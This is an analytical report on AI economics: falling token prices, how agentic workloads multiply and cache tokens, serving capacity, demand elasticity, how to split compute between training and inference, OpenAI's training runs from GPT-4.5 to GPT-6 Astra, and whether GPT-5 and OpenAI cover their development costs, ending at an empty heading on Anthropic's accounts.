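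The price of a given level of performance also falls faster when that level is new, by 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis behind the average.

Other estimates of the yearly fall range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold, and cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that token prices for a given benchmark performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites work on the expected cost of a correct answer (the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success), which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When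 the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used measured costs per task and found a 30-fold fall in the year to August 2026. The 13-fold figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but the rate varies widely with the task and how long models have had the ability.

These are all prices, and a company can set prices below its costs. Nils Lehr made this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, pointing out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies. But subsidies probably explain only a small part of the fall. A company that went from a gross margin of 50% to selling at half its cost would cut its price fourfold, and could do so only once, while a price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years.

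A customer who always wants the best model benefits much less from falling prices. New models have sometimes been cheaper than the ones they replaced. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. But in May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6, which by Epoch AI's measure was about as capable as the best OpenAI model of the previous August. Most of the savings go to customers who are content with last year's level of capability. A developer can also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, but each answer then costs more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this extra cost may not last, because the price of reaching a given capability falls so fast.

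The cost of a finished task also includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result. Suppose each attempt uses $1 of tokens and $10 of an employee's time, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $22. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, each success costs $20.15, about 8% less. For this reason, another commenter on the article, who writes as Mira, expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices. Cheaper tokens substantially reduce the cost of a finished task only where tokens are most of that cost or where software can check the work.

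### How agents multiply tokens

An agent sends the model a new request at each step, and the request normally contains everything that has happened so far. Suppose that each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 input tokens

The finished transcript is only 100,000 tokens long. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, reading it once would cost $0.30, but the agent's input costs $7.65. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps to 100 roughly quadruples it, to 10.1 million tokens.

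Coding agents can read far more tokens than they write. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request contained 142,000 input tokens, and the median answer contained 444. In 44% of the sessions, the agent started subagents to handle part of the work. SemiAnalysis included only sessions with at least 20 requests, from users who had agreed to share them, so long sessions are over-represented. Epoch AI cites lower averages from OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many models. Requests in general averaged about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, while requests from coding agents averaged about 25,000 input tokens.

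Caching avoids most of the rereading. The provider keeps the KV cache from the previous step, so the model only processes what is new. In the 50-step example, 2.45 million of the 2.55 million input tokens are repeats, or 96%. Measurements in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) are very similar, showing that servers could reuse stored results for more than 95% of tokens. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the agent's input bill would fall from $7.65 to about $1.04, which is still more than three times the cost of reading the transcript once.

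A cache is only useful if the new request begins exactly as the old one did. If an application changes something near the start, such as the time of day in its instructions, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. Caches also take up a lot of memory. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so a session of 142,000 tokens takes up about 5 gigabytes. While the agent waits for a program to run, the provider must keep the cache where it is, move it to slower memory, or delete it and redo prefill later.

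Caching saves little during decoding, because the chips must still read the user's whole cache to generate each token. With about 100 sessions of that length on a rack, reading the caches takes as long as reading the parameters. Adding more users then saves less and less, because users can't share cache reads.

An application can also send easy steps to a cheaper model, but this saves less than the list prices suggest. One model can't use another's cache, so a cheap model brought in at step 50 has to read all 100,000 tokens of context. If the input prices of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 differ by the same ratio as their output prices, switching to Kimi K2.6 costs as much as about 13,300 full-price input tokens on GPT-5.5. Staying with GPT-5.5 costs as much as about 11,800, if it charges a tenth of the full price for the 98,000 tokens it has cached and full price for the other 2,000. Cheap models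 work better as subagents that start with a short set of instructions and return a short result. Even then, the main agent may need several extra steps to recover from a cheap model's mistake.

### Is there enough capacity?

Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. The demand figure is based partly on the number of tokens Google processes and partly on an estimate by the research outlet Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. The supply figure combines growth in the chips' total arithmetic speed (3.4-fold a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold). Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long transcripts.

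But the two growth rates aren't directly comparable. The tenfold figure is for tokens that companies actually served, which can't exceed what the available chips produce. If capacity grew 3.4-fold while tokens grew tenfold, each unit of capacity must have produced about three times as many tokens as the year before, through smaller models, better software, caching or less idle time. The figures would indicate an approaching shortage only if people had wanted ten times as many tokens from the same models at the same prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data can't establish this.

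Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as people at those companies, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips could meet all of that demand with prompts of 25,000 tokens or fewer, but with prompts of 128,000 they produce only 500 million tokens a second, enough for only the low end of the range. The true supply is larger, because those chips are about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate for long prompts also assumes that the chips process every prompt from scratch, whereas real agents reuse most of it. A general shortage therefore looks unlikely, but one is plausible for the largest models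 and the longest sessions.

Capacity for agents may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold. The 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Growth in capacity may slow, though. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

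Anthropic's customers were already experiencing shortages in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and that Anthropic had capped usage at peak hours. It also reported, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic scheduled training around those hours to reduce costs. The same chips can therefore serve customers at peak hours and train models at night, when some would otherwise be idle. When Anthropic introduced its caps, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. That suggests the shortage came partly from Anthropic's cautious buying before a surge in demand. Anthropic's later purchase of $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity fits that explanation.

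Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, expects the shortage to pass. In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), he argued that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres was on the way, and that the shortage in the first half of the year came from the sudden success of one use, software development. Quilici and colleagues partly support his second point, saying that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate traffic on commercial servers. But demand could jump again if agents become as useful in other office work as they are in programming.

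The planned supply of AI chips is large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of autumn 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. They based the estimate on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Delays in building data centres could postpone this capacity. Whether it is too much or too little depends on how much more people buy as the price falls.

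### How demand responds to price

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is above 1, purchases grow faster than the price falls, and total spending rises. Axios and CatalystNeuro both describe the AI market in these terms and call it a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

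A rough calculation seems to support them. It uses Josh You's estimates of the two companies' spending on computing power as a stand-in for spending on AI. In those estimates, spending grows threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the price of performance falls 13-fold over the same period, customers must be buying 39 to 52 times as much. For changes this large, elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in quantity divided by the logarithm of the fall in price, which gives 1.4 to 1.5.

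The calculation attributes all the growth in purchases to lower prices, which is a serious weakness, because models also became more capable and many people tried them for the first time. If demand at Anthropic would have grown fourfold in a year at constant prices, the remaining 13-fold growth in quantity exactly matches the fall in price, and elasticity is 1. If demand would have grown tenfold anyway, elasticity is only about 0.64, and spending was lower than it would have been without the price cuts. The spending figures also include R&D compute, and usage limits mean that some customers bought less than they wanted. Rising bills are therefore compatible with an elasticity above or below 1.

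The price elasticity of demand affects how much computing power is left for training. If elasticity is 1.5 and a 13-fold gain in efficiency reaches customers as lower prices, they buy about 47 times as much, and serving needs 3.6 times as many chips. If elasticity is 0.64, they buy about five times as much, and serving needs 60% fewer chips, which a developer could use for R&D. The response to a price cut on an unchanged model, when the seller had spare chips, would be a much better test of elasticity than total spending.

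## When is it better to run a model longer than to train a larger one?

A developer can get better answers from a model by spending more on training it or by running it longer on each request. Within limits, either can replace the other, and a simple calculation suggests that developers should spend similar amounts on both. Heavy use favours smaller models trained on more text, but it also justifies a larger training budget. OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run up to that point.

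### Counting operations

To process one token, chips perform about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. Training costs three times as much per token, because the software must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens, that gives

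training ≈ 6ND operations

serving T tokens ≈ 2NT operations

Serving therefore takes as much arithmetic as training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on (T = 3D), whatever its size. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each served token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so serving matches training after 30 trillion tokens. If all AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, the estimate cited earlier, a model with 1% of that traffic would serve 30 trillion tokens in about a week.

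Serving matches training in cost after fewer tokens than it does in compute, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when serving. If utilisation in serving is a third of that in training, the two costs are equal after 10 trillion tokens. Caching delays this point because a cached token needs very little new arithmetic, while long prompts bring it forward. The 6ND figure also leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning. If the training run is a tenth of all R&D compute, serving takes 300 trillion tokens to use as much compute as all R&D.

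### Why the two budgets might be similar

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Ege Erdil, starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as serving, so a year of serving took about as much arithmetic as a training run. Erdil argued that the two had good reason to match.

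Suppose a developer can cut its spending on inference tenfold, with no loss in the quality of its answers, by spending ten times as much on training. If it now spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, spending 10 on each instead would cut its total from 101 to 20. Spending 100 on training and 1 on inference would bring the total back to 101.

More generally, let a be spending on training and b spending on inference over the model's life, and suppose that the answers are equally good whenever a·b^α has the same value. Raising b by 1% then lets the developer cut a by about α%. This saves money if α% of a is more than 1% of b, and the opposite change saves money if it is less. The developer can save nothing more when the two amounts are equal, which means

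b = αa

Calculus gives the same result. If a·b^α = K, the total bill is K/b^α + b. Its derivative with respect to b, 1 − αa/b, is zero when b = αa, so inference's share of the lowest bill is α/(1 + α).

If α is ½, a tenfold increase in training improves quality as much as a hundredfold increase in inference, and the mix with the smallest total has twice as much training as inference. A developer that used 150 units for each could raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and get the same quality with about 283 units instead of 300.

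For evidence on α, Erdil used a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who collected the largest exchanges between training and inference compute that various techniques allow. The first two columns of figures below come from that review, and the last two follow from them.

| Technique | Change in training | Opposite change in inference | Implied α | Inference's share in the cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
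| Smaller model, more training data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 1.7 | 63% |
| Tree search in games (exploring many possible moves) | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 0.5 | 33% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 0.7 | 41% |

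These rates are averages over wide ranges, and the rate at a developer's own position could be quite different. Still, they all imply that inference makes up between a third and two-thirds of the total. One budget would be more than ten times the other only if α were below 0.1 or above 10.

A small departure from the best split between training and inference adds almost nothing to the total cost. With α = 1, a developer that spends twice as much on one as on the other pays only 6% more than it needs to, rising to 25% more at four to one and 74% more at ten to one. OpenAI had little reason to avoid a fairly uneven split, so its roughly even one in 2025 is weak evidence that it follows this logic. It is also unclear which costs belong in a. The argument concerns one model, but most R&D compute goes into experiments that may improve several. In 2024, OpenAI's inference cost far more than its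 final training runs but far less than all its R&D compute.

Erdil's argument assumes that the developer knows how much customers will use the model, and that an operation costs the same in training as in serving. The exchange between training and inference only has to hold near the developer's actual mix of spending, but a developer can exhaust it. One that already serves the smallest model able to do the job, and still spends nine-tenths of its budget on inference, may have no cheaper mix available. Erdil thought this was the most plausible way for the conclusion to be wrong, though researchers might also find new ways to trade one for the other.

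The formula implies that a company serving more tokens has reason to spend more on training, as long as the trade-off between training and inference holds. If customers want ten times as many tokens and α is 1, the cheapest response is to multiply training spending by about 3.2 (the square root of ten), which cuts the cost per token by the same factor. Inference spending then also rises about 3.2-fold. For other values of α, training spending grows in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power α/(1 + α).

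### Smaller models, longer training

The most common way to make this exchange is to train a smaller model on more text. The usual starting point is a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who modelled how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, depends on its size and data:

loss = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model or the training data grows. The study found that, for a fixed training budget, developers should increase N and D at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this was a surprise, because most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

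The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training alone. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) adds the cost of serving and finds that the best model becomes smaller, and its training longer, as the expected number of served tokens approaches the size of the training set. The table shows the effect for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The smaller models in the table have the same loss, calculated with the coefficients from the Chinchilla study (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, p = 0.34, q = 0.28).

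| Active parameters | Training tokens needed | Training operations | Training plus 30 trillion served tokens | Training plus 300 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 12.0 × 10²⁴ | 66.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 billion | 23 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 36.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 25 billion | 99 trillion | 14.8 × 10²⁴ | 16.3 × 10²⁴ | 29.8 × 10²⁴ |

Halving the model from 100 billion to 50 billion parameters adds about 15% to the cost of training and halves the cost of serving, so it pays for itself after about 9 trillion served tokens. Halving it again, to 25 billion, pays for itself only after about another 150 trillion served tokens, and the developer would have to find 99 trillion tokens of equally good text to train it on. A model with fewer than about 9 billion parameters can't reach the same loss, however much text it is trained on.

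In practice, small models may need even more text than the table suggests, because Sardana and colleagues found evidence that the usual way of fitting the formula overestimates the benefit of extra data in very long training runs. But they also found that small models kept improving with more text per parameter, and said further work was needed to show whether this continues beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter or in larger models.

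A developer that expects to sample many answers to each question has a further reason to choose a small model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave every model the same inference budget, so that smaller models got more attempts. With a budget of 140 billion operations per token, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 1-billion-parameter model gets 70. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

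1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 70 attempts give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. In that case, 70 attempts solve only about half the problems, and more attempts barely help. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled both the average difficulty and how difficulty varies between problems.

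They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best ones were much smaller and trained on far more data per parameter than Chinchilla's rule implies. They then trained models of this kind, which did better than models with the Chinchilla ratio, even after fine-tuning on examples. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results for frontier-sized budgets are extrapolations. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one. Software tests can often do that for code, but a lawyer with 70 draft contracts would have to read them all.

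### What longer reasoning buys

Repeated attempts are one form of inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to get a better result. Reasoning models use another form, writing out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning. A model that writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer generates 17 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer directly.

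*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the benefit of longer reasoning in two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, mainly on 60 competition mathematics problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000, 50.2% with 6,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The gain from each extra 2,000 tokens fell from 8.7 percentage points to 3.6. The gain from each doubling fell less, from 8.7 points to 7.3, and for the other model, s1, from 8.6 to 5.3. The same scores can therefore look like a plateau when plotted against tokens and like steady progress when plotted against doublings. Each doubling needs twice as many extra tokens as the one before, so the cost still rises steeply.

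How soon the gains flatten depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off quickly on easier mathematics tests, but only at much larger inference budgets on competition problems and PhD-level science. Extra inference could not make up for a model that was too weak for the problem.

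*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) relates this to the skill of the base model, meaning the model before any extra inference. Under the formula for repeated attempts, going from one attempt to ten raises a 10% chance of success to 65%, but it raises a 0.1% chance to only 1% and a 95% chance to almost 100%. Extra attempts therefore help most when a model can solve the problem but doesn't do so reliably.

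Frontier models can make use of far larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The limit was 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, which was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. When the transcript grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. It could also submit new answers after a failure.

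Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Extra tokens helped less on other benchmarks. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

Some of these gains would be hard to obtain in ordinary use. In one version of the test, the software told the model whether each submission was correct, and the model could try up to 999 times. A customer with an unsolved problem has no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also ran the main benchmarks without it, and found that the feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Large token budgets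 are also expensive. At $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used 30 million tokens would cost $300 before any discount for cached tokens.

These results mean that α in Erdil's formula varies between tasks and changes as models improve. Where extra inference no longer helps, α is close to zero, and the developer should move spending to training. Where a newer model can make good use of millions of tokens, α is higher, and more of the budget should go to inference. A developer that sells one model for many tasks has to compromise, but it can let customers pay for longer reasoning on the tasks that need it.

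### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, by contrast, used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figures.

The main explanation is that post-training suddenly offered much better returns. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found that reinforcement learning for reasoning could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that once needed $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving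 is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small one, as well as suitable tasks and data, which take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

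A shortage of chips was another constraint. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that a GPT-5 that followed the old trend would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for inference, which by one estimate took 44% of its computing power. So customer demand probably helped limit the size of the run.

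But GPT-5 is a poor example of a company giving up development to serve customers. The comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, which is what matters for laws with compute thresholds. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power in total than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI had moved effort from pre-training to post-training and research. Transformer points to xAI's Grok 4 as another reason to value that research, because it had more pre-training data than any earlier model but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

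Epoch AI also predicted that the saving would be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of the cost of pre-training and grew at that rate, it would cost as much as pre-training after eight months, and developers could no longer scale it up cheaply. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or training tasks.

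OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company described the training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, as saying that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training for the first time. Without that detail, the large total could have come from reinforcement learning alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Grace Blackwell models (The Next Web, 2026).

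OpenAI has not said how many operations the run took or how long it lasted, but a rough comparison with GPT-4.5 shows that Epoch AI's forecast was almost certainly right. A Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them are about as fast as 250,000 H100s. At equal utilisation, Astra's cluster could do all the work of GPT-4.5's run in 66 days, even if that run was at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for both the number of chips and the length. With the middle values used earlier, it would need 29 days.

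In Transformer's article, you forecast more specifically that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. The published details about Astra aren't enough to tell whether that forecast is right. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would need about five months to reach 10²⁷ operations, or less time if OpenAI used lower-precision arithmetic or many more chips.

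### Better models make inference worth more

Erdil's calculation holds answer quality constant, so more training means less inference. A developer might instead want the best answers its budget can buy. If a higher a·b^α means better answers, the best mix is still b = αa, but doubling the total budget doubles both a and b. Training and inference are then complements, because more of one makes the other more useful. A company can therefore spend more on serving every year without cutting back on training.

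McFadyen and colleagues' results support this view, since newer models got more out of the same large token budgets. But the results don't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, because the newer models probably also had better post-training. The same doubt applies to Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for the model's abilities. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens. OpenAI selected these results for a product launch, but they are what one would expect if better training makes each token more productive.

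A provider can charge more for tokens that are more productive. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost $30 in May. Suppose an older model uses 100,000 output tokens per attempt at the lower price and succeeds 30% of the time, while a newer one uses 80,000 at the higher price and succeeds 42% of the time (the token counts are invented). Counting only tokens, each success costs $10.00 with the old model and $9.52 with the new one, which gives the customer little reason to switch. If an employee also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs per success rise to $43 and $33. Switching then saves the customer about a quarter, even though each token costs two-thirds more.

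Heavy use also makes a large training run easier to afford. A run that costs $350 million, about the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, adds $11.67 to the cost of each million tokens if the model serves 30 trillion tokens, but only 12 cents if it serves 3,000 trillion. A developer with a lot of traffic can therefore afford a run that would ruin a smaller developer, provided customers keep using the model long enough to cover the cost.

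In the short run, training and serving still compete for the same chips, as they did at OpenAI in early 2025, but new data centres ease the shortage. According to The Next Web, Huang said that another 400,000 GPUs were coming online after the ones that trained Astra.

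## Do models earn back what they cost to develop?

GPT-5 probably did not earn back its development cost. During its four months as OpenAI's main model, the company's products brought in about $2 billion more than they cost to run, but OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Anthropic's revenue did cover all its operating costs, including work on future models, in the second quarter of 2026, but the company returned to a small operating loss in the third.

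### GPT-5's four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated GPT-5's profits for Epoch AI from press reports and OpenAI's statements. They had no revenue figures for individual models, so they counted everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2's on December 11, including older models and all ChatGPT subscriptions.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth, revenue during GPT-5's period was about $6.1 billion, or 47% of the year's total. The study bases its estimate of inference costs on a reported gross margin of 33% on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies a cost of $8.8 billion for the year. It assigns 47% of that cost to GPT-5's period, in line with the period's share of revenue, and adds $0.2 billion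 for other equipment. The study first appeared in January 2026, and a March update raised the inference estimate based on new information.

| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and other equipment | 4.3 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 |
| Staff outside R&D | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 |
| Result before R&D | −0.1 |

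The gross margin is about 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. The result before R&D is less certain, partly because Sevilla and colleagues had to guess that 40% of staff pay went to running products. That result also excludes Microsoft's reported 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, which they treat as a split of profit between the two companies rather than a cost of running models. Including it would add about $1.2 billion to the loss.

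Nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to serving free users. Serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion, so if OpenAI counted free users as a marketing expense, it would report a gross margin of about 66% for the year instead of 33%, with the same total loss. The higher margin is a better guide to what a paying customer is worth, but it leaves out the cost of attracting customers with a free product.

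A model breaks even when

monthly gross profit × months in use ≥ development cost

GPT-5 made a gross profit of about $2 billion over four months, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to cover its development cost of about $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. The table shows how this result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Development cost | Gross profit per month | Months needed |
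|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | $5 billion | $0.50 billion | 10 |
| Gross margin of 25% | $5 billion | $0.38 billion | 13 |
| Gross margin of 45% | $5 billion | $0.68 billion | 7 |
| Eight months of R&D instead of four | $10 billion | $0.50 billion | 20 |
| Final training run only | $0.35 billion | $0.50 billion | less than 1 |

Even a typical software company's gross margin of 70% to 80% would not have let GPT-5 earn back its development costs. OpenAI would have needed 83% to recover $5 billion from $6 billion of revenue. Which costs count as development matters much more than the margin. If only the final training run is counted, GPT-5 appears to have paid for itself within weeks. The last row uses the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final run, which probably took more computing power than GPT-5's.

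Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to decide how much of OpenAI's R&D belongs to GPT-5. The model built on earlier reasoning models such as o1 and o3, some of the money went on failed experiments, and some of the research will help GPT-6. They started counting after o3's release in April, which they consider conservative, and included four months' worth of an estimated $15 billion in R&D spending for the year. That sum covers researchers' pay as well as computing power, and presumably some projects unrelated to GPT-5. An advantage of this method is that it counts every dollar of R&D exactly once if OpenAI replaces its main model every four months and each model has to cover the R&D of the four months before it.

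The ten-month figure also assumes that gross profit stays level. OpenAI's revenue was growing about 11% a month, and if gross profit had grown at that rate, GPT-5 would have needed only eight months to break even. But much of that growth depended on OpenAI staying competitive, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. If GPT-5's gross profit had instead shrunk by 20% a month after the fourth month, it would have earned only another $2 billion, however long OpenAI sold it, and would never have broken even.

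Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both suggested that models pay for themselves, and that their companies lose money only because they are developing more expensive successors. This is possible in principle. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion in gross profit the next year, while the company spends $5 billion on the model after it. The first model earns twice what it cost, but the company still loses $3 billion that year. The GPT-5 estimate is evidence against the claim because it compares the model's gross profit with R&D spending before the model's release, not with spending on its successor.

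### OpenAI's losses

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that inference and R&D cost OpenAI about $23.8 billion in 2025. Its revenue was $13.1 billion. After paying for inference alone, the company would have had about $4.3 billion left, and Microsoft's share of revenue would have reduced that by about $2.6 billion, to $1.7 billion. Staff, marketing and administration cost about $1.9 billion in GPT-5's four months alone, so OpenAI would probably have lost money in 2025 even without any R&D.

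OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that it rose nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026, driven by demand for newer models and business products. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%. The losses exclude employees' pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

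OpenAI's margin improved even though its costs grew by more than its revenue. The margins imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters and costs by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If this continued, the margin would improve every quarter but OpenAI would never make a profit. It could still avoid this if its R&D spending levelled off while sales kept rising.

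OpenAI's run-rate revenue is also an unreliable basis for forecasts. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### Anthropic's accounts

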